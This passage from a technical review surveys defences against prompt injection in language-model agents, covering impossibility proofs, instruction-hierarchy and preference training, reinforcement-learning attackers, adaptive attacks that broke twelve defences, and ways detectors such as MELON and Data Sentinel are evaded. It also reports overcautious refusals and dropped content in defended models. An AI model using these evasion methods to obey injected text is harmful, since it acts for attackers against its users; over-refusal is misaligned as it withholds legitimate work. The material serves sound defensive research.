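Pant and colleagues combine these premises in three steps. They first argue that any defence inside the model must depend on learned distinctions, because the model can't identify sources perfectly. They then observe that for some encoding *u*\*, training doesn't guarantee the right decision. Finally, they move from the claim that the defence "cannot guarantee" equal treatment of *u*\* to the claim that the model does treat it differently. This doesn't follow, because the model might still make the right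 decision without a guarantee.

A transformer can satisfy all three premises and still have perfect semantic-faithful control. Suppose training has left it with the same probability of refusing, or of calling each tool, whatever the input. It still uses shared embeddings, its attention still gives weight to untrusted text, and its training was finite. Such a model would be useless as an assistant, but a valid proof would have to show why a useful model can't have such control too, and the three premises don't show that.

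The proof also considers only guarantees based on training examples. A guarantee could instead come from analysing a finished model's weights, just as engineers can verify a program without running it on every input. This would be very difficult for a large language model, but the theorem gives no reason to think it is impossible.

The argument still shows a limit on what developers can infer from testing, because a model that has resisted every attack so far may fail on the next one. The theorem can't be used to estimate how often this will happen, because a model that fails once in a trillion attempts and one that fails half the time both lack a guarantee. It therefore doesn't help a company decide whether a model's attack success rate is low enough for a particular job.

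Pant and colleagues also exempt several designs:

- models that process instructions and data with separate encoders, which interact only through a restricted connection
- models with hard attention masks that stop untrusted text from entering control decisions
- systems in which an external policy engine, meaning software outside the model, decides which tool calls to allow

The theorem does not cover an assistant's decision to send an email if ordinary software must approve it, even if the assistant runs on a standard transformer. Pant and colleagues also exempt models with a permanent source label that users can't change, and they name *ASIDE* as an early example. But *ASIDE* labels tokens only at the input. Untrusted text still passes through ordinary attention afterward, and the model still learns from finite training. An exemption from the theorem therefore does not show that a design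 is secure.

### Other impossibility arguments

Some researchers treat the question as settled without a formal proof. Narisetty and colleagues write that software outside the model must keep control and data separate because the model can't, and call this "the structural fact the whole field rests on". Their evidence is that natural language lacks a formal grammar and that current models perform poorly in tests.

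Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, offer a theorem about systems that put trusted and untrusted text in one token stream and separate them only by content. They claim that for any such system, some text exists that the model will treat as a trusted instruction "with non-zero probability". This condition is very weak, because a model that samples its tokens at random normally gives every token some chance, so even a harmless email has a tiny probability of leading to a forbidden tool call. Their proof is a sketch that mostly assumes what it needs to show, which is that an attacker can always cross a learned boundary. They say their result means only that training can't provide a deterministic guarantee, not that every system will be compromised.

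A more rigorous result concerns wrappers, programs that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove that a wrapper can't have all three of these properties:

- similar prompts produce similar rewrites (continuity)
- safe prompts pass through unchanged (utility)
- the result is always safe (completeness)

Suppose we give each prompt a risk score and call it safe if the score is below 5. Suppose also that a series of prompts scoring 4.9, 4.99, 4.999 and so on gets ever closer to a prompt scoring exactly 5. The wrapper must leave every prompt in the series unchanged because they are all safe. Since similar prompts must produce similar rewrites, it must also leave the prompt scoring 5 unchanged. But that prompt isn't safe, so the wrapper isn't complete.

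The argument requires prompts to form a continuous space, while real text changes in jumps from one token to another. For finite sets of prompts, Bhatt and colleagues prove separately that a complete wrapper must turn some different prompts into the same one, but this is harmless if the wrapper replaces every attack with a blank message. A computer has checked their proofs, which confirms the logic but not that the assumptions describe language models. Bhatt and colleagues state that the theorem doesn't cover training, changes to the architecture, or filters that reject a prompt instead of rewriting it.

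*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) uses cryptography to show a limit on filters that are much faster than the model they protect. Roughly, an attacker can hide a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter doesn't. The theorem assumes that these puzzles have no shortcut, and it applies to a specially constructed model that responds to harmful requests almost exactly as the original model does but can also solve the puzzles. It doesn't show that existing models can be attacked this way, and a filter as powerful as the model might still work.

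The broadest argument comes from computability theory, the study of what programs can compute. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) consider a guard that checks a model's output against a policy before anyone uses it. They prove that if the model can produce every possible string, a perfect guard exists only when the policy is decidable, meaning that some program can always determine whether an output breaks it.

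Many natural policies are not decidable. Suppose the guard must block every program that would delete the user's files. An attacker can take any harmless program and append a command that deletes the files. The command runs only if the original program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine in every case whether another program will finish. A guard that blocks all the harmful programs must therefore also block infinitely many harmless ones. *LLM Censorship* (2023) had used a related result, Rice's theorem, to make a similar argument about outputs that describe programs.

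This has little to do with transformers, since a perfect guard would be just as impossible if a person or an ordinary program had written the output. Amer and colleagues also note that their theorem sets no minimum average error rate. A perfect guard can exist if outputs have a maximum length. Software that sees every action before it happens can also perfectly enforce a list of forbidden actions. For example, it can enforce a rule against emailing anyone outside the company just by checking the address.

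### What image classifiers suggest

Without a proof, the history of adversarial examples may be the best evidence that separation will remain unachievable. Adversarial examples are inputs that attackers alter to make a machine-learning model fail, such as a photograph with its pixels changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) describes the problem as largely unsolved after a decade of work. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), researchers used adaptive attacks to break more than 50 defences published at leading conferences. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites this history as its first reason for not relying on a model's own resistance.

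*Position* (2025), a paper on security research in machine learning, argues that security problems are less clearly defined and harder to solve for language models, and that progress is harder to measure. An attacker who alters a photograph usually has to keep the changes small, while someone who writes a malicious email can say anything. *Adversarial Alignment* predicted that researchers would break fewer defences for language models because most researchers would find the attacks too expensive to run. That prediction now looks too pessimistic about outside testing, since Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences the same year.

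Research on images has also produced some guarantees. Bhatt and colleagues mention certified defences, which come with a proof about a particular trained model. One method, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. Developers can then show, with high confidence, that no change below a certain size would alter the result. The method doesn't transfer easily to emails, because a reworded instruction isn't a small change in the same sense. But it shows that a model trained on finite examples can still have a guarantee that covers inputs nobody has tested.

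Defending against prompt injection may also be easier in one respect than classifying altered images. An image classifier's only evidence of what a picture shows is the pixels an attacker has altered. Chen and colleagues define prompt injection so that the system marks which parts of the input the model should trust. The model only has to avoid following instructions in emails, without judging which emails are malicious, and developers can train it directly to do that.

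## Training models to ignore injected instructions

Training can make a model much more resistant to injected instructions, but how much it helps depends on the attacks used. Researchers first generated simple attacks from templates. In newer methods, a second language model searches for attacks that still work on the defended model, and developers train the defended model on those.

### The instruction hierarchy

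OpenAI researchers proposed the instruction hierarchy in 2024 and trained a model to follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflicted. They used an early version of the ranking described above, which had no separate level for developers' messages.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) states the rule precisely. All possible responses are allowed at first. Each instruction, from the highest rank to the lowest, then rules out the responses that don't satisfy it, unless that would leave none. Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN, the developer wants answers in French and the user asks for the PIN. The model should answer in French without giving the PIN.

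Taken literally, this rule doesn't separate instructions from data. If a user asks for a summary of an email, and the email asks the assistant to forward some invoices, the two requests don't conflict, so the assistant could follow both. The hierarchy prevents this only if a higher-ranked message forbids acting on requests in emails, or if the model has learned to infer such a ban from the user's request.

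IH-Challenge is a set of training tasks that OpenAI released in 2026. The training has three steps:

1. **Write the task.** A language model writes a high-priority instruction, such as "include the word 'kiwi'", and leaves a blank for a lower-priority message. It also writes a short program that checks whether a response obeys the instruction.
2. **Find an attack.** A second model, with no safety guardrails, writes a message for the blank. It tests the message on the current version of the defended model, sees whether the response passed the check, and revises the message until it stops or uses up its budget.
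3. **Train on it.** The defended model responds to the final message several times. The program scores each response, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

The researchers kept the tasks easy so that a failure would mean the model had obeyed the wrong instruction, not that it couldn't do the task. They used programs to check responses because a model can learn to exploit a language model judge's mistakes. The attacks also become harder during training because the attacking model, though it never changes, has to beat a defended model that keeps improving.

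A model could do well on many of these tasks by refusing anything that mentions a password. To prevent this, some tasks contain a password that the instructions describe as not confidential, and a model fails if it refuses to reveal it. When Guo and colleagues left out the tasks with non-confidential passwords, average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for avoiding unnecessary refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%. Helpfulness on a separate safety test fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

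*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes a similar method, which also prompts the model to reason about how the system and user messages relate before it answers. The method trains the model on conflicting messages that are fixed in advance, which Guo and colleagues consider weaker than training on attacks that respond to the model.

To test the trained version of GPT-5-Mini, Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack it and offered bounties, usually $510 shared among those who broke a given type of task. The attackers could refine their messages as they went. They broke the original model on 36.2% of tasks, with an average of 33 attempts per task, and the trained model on 11.7%, with an average of 52. The success rate per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%. Adding a second copy of the model to check responses reduced the share of broken tasks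 to 7.1%.

These people attacked IH-Challenge tasks, so the results are better evidence about protecting high-priority rules than about handling hostile emails. The share of injections the model resisted rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal test for agents, which used a fixed set of attacks, but only from 88% to 91% on CyberSecEval 2, a public test.

### Preferred and rejected answers

*StruQ* (2024) trains a model to ignore instructions hidden in data. A program puts the prompt and the data in separate parts of a fixed format. In the training examples, the data contains an injected instruction and the target answer ignores it.

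*SecAlign* (2024) adds an example of an answer the model should avoid. In one training example, the user asks for a recipe for the dish named in the data, and the data says "Omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga. The preferred answer is an omelette recipe, and the rejected answer is about yoga. The researchers can get the preferred answer by giving a model the recipe task without the question, and the rejected answer by asking the question on its own, so they don't need a model that already resists injections.

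The training method is direct preference optimisation. For an input *x* with preferred answer *y*₊ and rejected answer *y*₋, it minimises

loss = −log σ( β log [π(*y*₊|*x*) / π₀(*y*₊|*x*)] − β log [π(*y*₋|*x*) / π₀(*y*₋|*x*)] ).

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, π₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the original. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When training starts, π and π₀ are equal, so the loss is −log ½, or about 0.69. If β is 1 and training makes the recipe four times as likely and the yoga answer a quarter as likely, the loss falls to −log(16/17), or about 0.06.

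Chen and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B completed 59.8% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks without a defence, but only 6.2% with SecAlign. In earlier tests, on smaller models and without agent tasks, SecAlign had seemed to have little effect on ordinary performance. One cause of the drop was the shortcut described earlier, in which a model trained with every injection at the end of the data learned to ignore the last instruction it saw. The successor method, Meta-SecAlign, puts about half of the injections at the beginning.

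The other cause was that SecAlign took its answers from a dataset written by text-davinci-003, an old OpenAI model, so the training also pushed Llama towards that model's style. Meta-SecAlign instead uses answers that Llama wrote before the training. With this change and the varied positions, Llama completed 84.5% of the tasks. Training on answers from GPT-5, a much stronger model, gave lower utility and worse security. Attacks on the SEP test then succeeded 36.2% of the time, compared with 4.0% after training on Llama's own answers.

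Llama's utility rose from 59.8% to 84.5% because defensive training happened to fix a problem in the original model, which often failed to produce a usable tool call or repeated calls in a loop. Chen and colleagues couldn't determine why the training fixed this. Utility fell by one to two percentage points on the three other models they tested, so Llama's gain doesn't mean that defensive training generally improves agents.

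Meta-SecAlign reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks on Llama-3.3-70B from 14.7% to 1.9%. In a simpler test without tools, Chen and colleagues also used the model's internal numbers to search for a string of characters that would make an attack succeed. This attack succeeded 98.1% of the time against the undefended model, 53.8% against SecAlign and 47.1% against Meta-SecAlign.

### An attacker that learns

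In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. OpenAI used this method to train a model to attack the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise the draft and repeat the simulation several times before submitting a final version.

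When the attacker finds a new class of successful attack, OpenAI trains the agent on it, focusing on the attacks the agent currently fails to resist. Engineers also use the records to improve monitoring and other safeguards. The attacker then starts again on the updated agent. If OpenAI sees new techniques in real attacks, it can imitate those too. One round of this cycle led to the retrained agent that all Atlas users had by December 2025.

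OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it can read the agent's reasoning, which the company hides from users. It found attacks that took tens or even hundreds of steps, including some that human testers had missed. But OpenAI didn't publish attack success rates from before and after the retraining, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped.

Other experiments show why fixed tests can't replace this kind of attacker. *PISmith* (2026) reports that an attacker trained by reinforcement learning reached a 95% success rate against GPT-5-nano on a set of agent tasks where every fixed attack had failed. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacker against their improved GPT-5-Mini without updating the model, the attacker's success rate rose steadily. It rose much more slowly when a second model checked the responses.

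### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In their 2025 tests of 12 defences, Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack. One used a model's internal numbers to search for effective text, one trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, and one had a language model repeatedly vary the most promising attempts. The fourth kind came from more than 500 participants in a public competition. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work and checked the successful attacks by hand.

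| Defence | How it works | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text so the model can tell trusted from untrusted | Over 95% success |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by automated search | 98% (jailbreaks) |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% (jailbreaks) |
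| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Success in every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer the answer to the user's request | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate model to detect attacks | Over 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to detect attacks | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the data distracts a model from a secret task | Bypassed in every case |
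| MELON | Runs the agent a second time without the user's request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Nasr and colleagues mostly followed each defence's original evaluation, so the tasks, models and definitions of success differ, and the percentages can't be used to rank the defences. The important comparison is between fixed and adaptive attacks on the same defence. Meta-SecAlign, for example, had reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but a search that adapted to the defence reached 96%.

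People did better than the automated methods. On a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the competition's participants together found a successful attack for every one. A developer who tests a model only with an automated attacker could therefore miss attacks that a person would find.

The results are strong evidence against training on a fixed set of attacks, but they don't show that all defensive training fails. Nasr and colleagues point out that image classifiers became meaningfully more robust only when researchers generated new attacks throughout training. OpenAI's cycle and IH-Challenge both do this, and neither was among the 12 defences.

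### When a larger collection of attacks gives a weaker defence

Generating more attacks doesn't guarantee better training either. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two published attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282.

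He and colleagues then trained separate copies of the model on each collection, using two methods. Reinforcement learning rewarded a copy for completing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. Imitation trained a copy to repeat the actions the original model had taken when there was no injection. They did the same with Llama-3.1-8B, then tried three unfamiliar attacks on each copy. Two of the attacks could revise their text over about 250 attempts per task. The table shows on how many of 40 tasks the most successful attack worked. Its last column is for a third attacker, which He and colleagues designed.

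| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 (27.5%) | 19 (47.5%) | 8 (20.0%) |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 (15.0%) | 5 (12.5%) | 1 (2.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 (25.0%) | 11 (27.5%) | 4 (10.0%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 (15.0%) | 8 (20.0%) | 2 (5.0%) |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but two of those three differences were only one or two tasks. The 40 tasks were also unusually vulnerable. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, the researchers chose them because simple attacks had already worked on the undefended Qwen3-4B. The experiment supports the claim that more attacks needn't produce a better defence, but it doesn't show that they usually produce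 a worse one.

He and colleagues think the problem is repetition. Once an attacker model finds a strategy that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can keep earning rewards by rewording that strategy for every task. RL-Hammer and PISmith both include methods to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer sometimes satisfied its measure of variety by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

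PIPETTE rewards new strategies instead. A language model describes how each successful attack redirected the agent, and software reduces thousands of descriptions to a smaller set of recurring strategies. A second language model then judges how well the known strategies explain each new attack, giving a score *E* between 0 and 1. The extra reward is

reward = success × (1 − *E*),

where success is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it didn't. A successful attack that the known strategies explain completely earns nothing extra, and one that they don't explain at all earns 1. The software regularly updates the set, so the attacker can't keep earning the reward by repeating a strategy that was once new.

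By this measure, RL-Hammer's and PISmith's collections of attacks soon stopped becoming more varied, while PIPETTE's continued to. Training on PIPETTE's collection gave the best defence in all four comparisons. But PIPETTE also collected the most attacks, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of variety. He and colleagues also haven't checked the scores against human judgement.

PIPETTE's defensive training also differs from the standard methods. It rewards the agent for checking whether a tool result contains instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's request. It then scores the individual tokens that the agent writes:

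token score = log [ *P*(token | told to ignore the injection) / *P*(token | told to obey it) ].

A token that is six times as likely under the hint to ignore the injection as under the other hint scores about 1.8, and training makes that token more likely. The agent sees neither hint when it acts, so it has to learn to behave as if it had been told to ignore the injection. A single score for the whole task can't teach this, because an agent that resists the injection but gives up too early gets the same score as one that obeys the attacker.

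After the full training, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against both small models. The two attacks that revise their text did better:

| Model | Undefended | Earlier trained defence | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5% / 17.5% | Meta-SecAlign: 2.5% / 12.5% | 0% / 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 40.0% / 70.0% | SecOPD: 15.0% / 30.0% | 2.5% / 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.0% / 92.5% | OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, already in the model | 5.0% / 10.0% |

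The two figures in each cell are for different search methods. PIPETTE did better than the earlier defence on every model, but the attackers were fairly weak. They ran on a four-billion-parameter model and had no special instructions for beating PIPETTE. Even with no defence, Llama-3.1-8B resisted the better attack on more than 80% of tasks. The 12.5% attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign is also far below the 96% that Nasr and colleagues achieved. Differences between the tests may explain part of that gap, but a stronger attacker could still succeed against PIPETTE more often than the 10% reported.

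### Filters and detectors

Developers can also put a filter in front of the model. PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers, usually trained on examples of both safe and malicious text, that label incoming text as one or the other. In tests by He and colleagues on Qwen3-4B, PromptGuard stopped every attack that simply told the agent to ignore its instructions. But when the attacker's text referred to the agent's own tools, 31.2% of attacks succeeded.

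PromptGuard can also stop the agent from doing its job, because it discards the whole document when it finds an injection. When an attack imitated the format of a conversation, PromptGuard reduced the attack's success rate to 0.24%, but the agent completed only 16.2% of users' tasks. The agent completed 31.9% without a defence and 58.1% with PIPETTE's training. An attacker who only wants to disrupt someone's work could therefore add an obvious injection to a document that the person needs.

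Other detectors look for the effects of an injection. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the incoming text. If the model fails, the text probably contains an instruction that the model followed instead. Nasr and colleagues evaded this check with text that redefined the user's task without appearing to replace it. MELON runs an agent normally, then runs it again with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from an injection. An attacker who knows this can write instructions that apply only when the agent isn't summarising.

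Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are useful because they are easy to install and they stop unsophisticated attacks. Some companies combine detectors with a model trained to ignore injected instructions, so an attacker has to beat both. Readers therefore need to know whether a published result is for the model alone or for the whole product.

### Results for current models

No attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, but that result was for a product with auto mode on, which scans incoming text and blocks dangerous actions. The Decoder reports that without auto mode, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time, compared with 0.93% for Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model.

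The order was different in Gray Swan's test of indirect injections, where attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.9% against Sonnet 5. thespacelab.tv's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) adds that the test used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios and that single attempts on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. If attempts were independent, that rate would give about 3.0% after 15 attempts.

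Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test included. But Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from users less often than the other models Anthropic compared it with. Resisting injected instructions and refusing harmful requests from users are separate abilities, so a buyer can't infer much about one from a good result on the other.

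Gray Swan ran the same test with the same number of attempts on each model, so its figures can be compared across models. It is reasonable to conclude that Opus 5 resisted those attacks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, whose attack success rate was ten times as high. But the test appears to use a fixed collection of attacks, so the result may not hold for adaptive ones. Opus 5's 2.0% is not comparable with PIPETTE's 10%, which came from up to 250 attempts on tasks selected for being vulnerable. Nor is it comparable with the 11.7% for OpenAI's trained GPT-5-Mini, which came from paid people trying to break a different kind of rule.

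SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes Cisco's tests of 15 commercial models. When the attacker could continue the conversation after a refusal, the success rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 3.6% to 16.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, and the models' ranking changed. Cisco calls these attacks prompt injections, but many seem closer to jailbreaks, since the attacker was talking directly to the model and some attacks sought material such as hate speech. Someone who plants text on a web page usually can't reply when it fails. The figures are a reason to distrust tests with only one message, but they don't measure how often indirect injection succeeds.

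A buyer comparing two products needs to know who chose the attacks, whether the attackers could adapt, how many attempts they had and which safeguards were on. Heaton (2026) argues in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that an honestly reported score can still support only a narrow claim.

### The cost of trained resistance

Training a model to ignore attacks can make it worse at ordinary work. In the first PIPETTE experiment, imitation gave lower attack success rates than reinforcement learning in every comparison, but it often harmed performance on ordinary tasks more. After imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama-3.1-8B completed 15.5% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, down from 40.2%. Part of its apparent security may have come from carrying out fewer tasks of any kind, including the attacker's.

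Training a model to ignore injected instructions can make it worse at some tasks even if its average score doesn't change. Peng and colleagues reported that SecOPD, their training method, had no effect on average utility across seven benchmarks. But when He and colleagues tested the same SecOPD-trained Qwen3.6-27B on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, it completed 84.5%, compared with 93.8% for the original model and 92.8% for PIPETTE's version. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5-Mini did no worse on science and mathematics tests after training, but its responses beat those of an older OpenAI model 66% of the time, down from 71%, and its score for user preferences also fell.

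A defended model can also leave out part of the text it was asked to process. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can avoid obeying an injected sentence either by treating it as data or by ignoring it, and that most tests count both as success. But if the task is to translate a contract, leaving out a sentence is an error even if the sentence looked like a command.

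Their benchmark, SecFid, tests for this difference. In one example, the user asks for a list of the universities in a text that also contains a question about which state Stanford University is in. A model that answers the question writes "California", one that treats it as data adds Stanford to the list, and one that ignores it does neither. Security is the share of cases in which the model doesn't obey the injected text, and fidelity is the share in which it doesn't ignore it.

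None of the 48 configurations tested did very well on both fidelity and security. Undefended Llama-3.3-70B had 96.5% fidelity but 47.8% security, while the SecAlign version had 71.0% fidelity and 99.3% security. Among Anthropic's models, security rose from 69.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 85.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, while fidelity fell from 77.3% to 67.7%. Increasing reasoning to the highest setting gave a better tradeoff, raising security by an average of 12.6 percentage points and lowering fidelity by 0.9.

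Chen and colleagues asked models to rewrite commands without carrying them out. Meta-SecAlign's version of Llama-3.3-70B did so correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original. This is compatible with SecFid's seemingly opposite result, because SecFid's fidelity score counts a translated command as a success even if the model also obeys it. The undefended model's 96.5% fidelity score therefore includes many responses that would be useless or dangerous. Rewriting commands on request may also be easier than preserving one unexpected command in a longer text.

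Hermon and colleagues argue that the best balance depends on the relative harm of the two errors. Suppose an organisation loses *h* each time a model obeys an injected passage and *s* each time it drops one. At their rates for Llama-3.3-70B, the average loss per passage is 0.522*h* + 0.035*s* without a defence and 0.007*h* + 0.290*s* with SecAlign. SecAlign is better if *h* is more than about half of *s*.

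But most commands in real documents are harmless. If only one in 1,000 is malicious, and the organisation loses nothing when the model obeys a harmless command or ignores a malicious one, *h* must be about 500 times *s* before SecAlign is worthwhile. This could easily be true for an agent that can transfer money, but probably not for a program that only translates public reports.

### What the benchmarks leave out

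A model can do very well on one benchmark and badly on another. In Chen and colleagues' tests, attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on AgentDojo and 52.6% on SEP. The rates for Gemini 3 Pro were 2.3% and 74.6%. AgentDojo's attacks are instructions to take harmful actions, such as sending money to a stranger, while SEP's are harmless questions. The companies may have trained their models to recognise dangerous requests without teaching them to ignore every instruction in data. That would protect against many attacks, but possibly not against one whose request looked like an ordinary part of the model's task.

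Benchmarks also cover a limited range of attacks. Damianakis and Psounis found that real attacks usually combine several techniques, and that widely used tests for agents omit some kinds of attack. Chen and colleagues tested Meta-SecAlign with an injection in only one message at a time, so they don't know how it would handle several messages that supported one another. They also trained it only on text. A later attack that hid instructions in images and revised them based on the model's responses worked on their defended Qwen3.6-27B.

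A high score for completing users' tasks under attack can be misleading, because an agent may complete the user's task and also carry out the attacker's. In one of He and colleagues' tests, SecOPD's version of Qwen3.6-27B completed 92.5% of users' tasks, slightly more than PIPETTE's 90.0%. But it also carried out the attacker's task 30% of the time, compared with 5% for PIPETTE.

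## Separate channels inside the model

A model trained to ignore injections still receives one list of tokens and relies on the tags and wording to determine which ones to follow. Some researchers have changed the network itself so that it processes privileged input and untrusted content differently, regardless of what the text contains.

The idea is nearly as old as the name "prompt injection". In *You can’t solve AI security problems with more AI*, Willison (2022) asked AI companies for an interface with two separate parameters, one for instructions and one for the text to process. A translation tool would put "translate this into French" in the first and the user's text in the second. He said he would trust only a clear, enforced separation. He suspected this was very hard to build, since the companies knew about the problem and would already have fixed it if they could.

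Separate fields for instructions and data help only if the model itself processes their contents differently. If a company's server joins the two fields into one list of tokens with a tag in between, the model gets the same input as before, without the separate steps that make a parameterised query safe. OpenAI already had a similar editing interface in 2022, but Willison pointed out that it didn't provide the protection he wanted. In 2024 he added that the system prompts most companies by then offered hadn't proved fully reliable either.

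### Segment embeddings

The smallest such change adds a label to every token's embedding. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses four labels, for the system message, the user's message, data and the model's own output. Each label is a list of numbers as long as an embedding. If "send" has the embedding (3, 1) and the data label is (0.2, −0.5), "send" in an email enters the model as (3.2, 0.5). The model learns the labels' numbers during training. For Llama-3-8B, whose embeddings have 4,096 numbers, the four labels add 16,384 numbers to the model's eight billion.

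A role tag appears only at the start of a message, and Wu and colleagues expect its effect to fade over a long document. With segment labels, the software labels every token according to where the text came from, so an attacker can't type a label.

The researchers fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. When the training data for Llama-2-13B contained no attacks, four fixed injections succeeded 34% of the time on average with the labels and 49% with special delimiter tokens alone. Training on examples of attacks reduced both rates to below 1%. When the injected text appeared at the beginning of the data as well as the end, the rates rose to 10% with labels and 17% with delimiters alone. Scores for ordinary answers hardly changed.

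The labels seem to depend on the delimiters. Across 17 attacks on the model trained without attack examples, adding labels without delimiter tokens left average resistance at about 25%, while adding both raised it to 51%.

The benefit was smaller and less consistent against an adaptive attacker. When GPT-4o repeatedly revised injections aimed at Llama-3-8B, the labels raised the share that the model resisted from 40% to 57% after basic training, but only from 65% to 70% after training on the instruction hierarchy. Adaptive jailbreaks defeated every version at least 96% of the time, but they are weak evidence about injection because a jailbreak request really does come from the user, and labeling it correctly doesn't make it safe.

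### Rotating the embeddings of data

*ASIDE* replaces the addition with a rotation. Instruction tokens keep their usual embeddings. For data tokens, the model splits the embedding into pairs of numbers and turns each pair by 90 degrees, which changes (*a*, *b*) to (−*b*, *a*). So

(3, 1) becomes (−1, 3).

The new pair has the same length as the old one. The two are at right angles because 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. The rotation is fixed, so it adds no parameters. In tests of eight angles on Qwen3-8B, 90 degrees gave the best separation.

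The researchers converted six existing models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on about 52,000 ordinary tasks. They left attacks out of the training data so that any improvement would come from the architecture. The standard models they compared received the same training, delimiter tokens and a prompt explaining which text was data. These are the results for four of the six, using the separation score and utility measure described earlier:

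| Model | Separation: standard | Separation: segment labels | Separation: rotation | Utility: standard | Utility: rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7% | 68.5% | 81.0% | 38.8% | 39.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% | 62.2% | 80.9% | 60.3% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8% | 41.9% | 64.1% | 71.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3% | 34.7% | 71.4% | 58.9% | 66.3% |

Rotation improved separation on all six models, while segment labels gave no consistent gain. However, rotation reduced utility on two of the models by one measure. Mistral 7B had the largest increase in separation, but its utility fell from 45.0% to 25.3%. Llama 3.1 8B's utility fell from 70.3% to 63.0%. A different test, in which GPT-4 judged the quality of answers, showed little change for either model.

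Rotation also made fixed attacks, which don't adapt to the defence, less successful. The average success rate for injections in emails, web pages and similar text fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. For a simpler set of attacks that tried to make the model print "hacked", it fell from 45.6% to 28.1%. This is a real improvement for a change that involves no security training, but the problem is far from solved when more than a quarter of these simpler attacks still work.

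The rotation may also be hard to transfer to agents. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied it to GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and the modified model could barely call tools. It completed 10% of AgentDojo's tasks and almost none on three other agent benchmarks. The failure may be due to how they adapted the method to a new kind of model, though they tried several versions, and three of the researchers had also worked on *ASIDE*.

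### Why later layers can ignore a label

Rotation guarantees that data enters the first layer looking different from instructions. It doesn't guarantee that later layers use the difference. Suppose a unit in some later layer responds to the word "send" by multiplying the word's two numbers by learned weights and adding the results. With weights of 3 and 1, the unit gives 10 for the instruction and 0 for the data:

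3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10, and 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0.

With weights of 2 and 4, it gives 10 for both:

2 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 10, and 2 × (−1) + 4 × 3 = 10.

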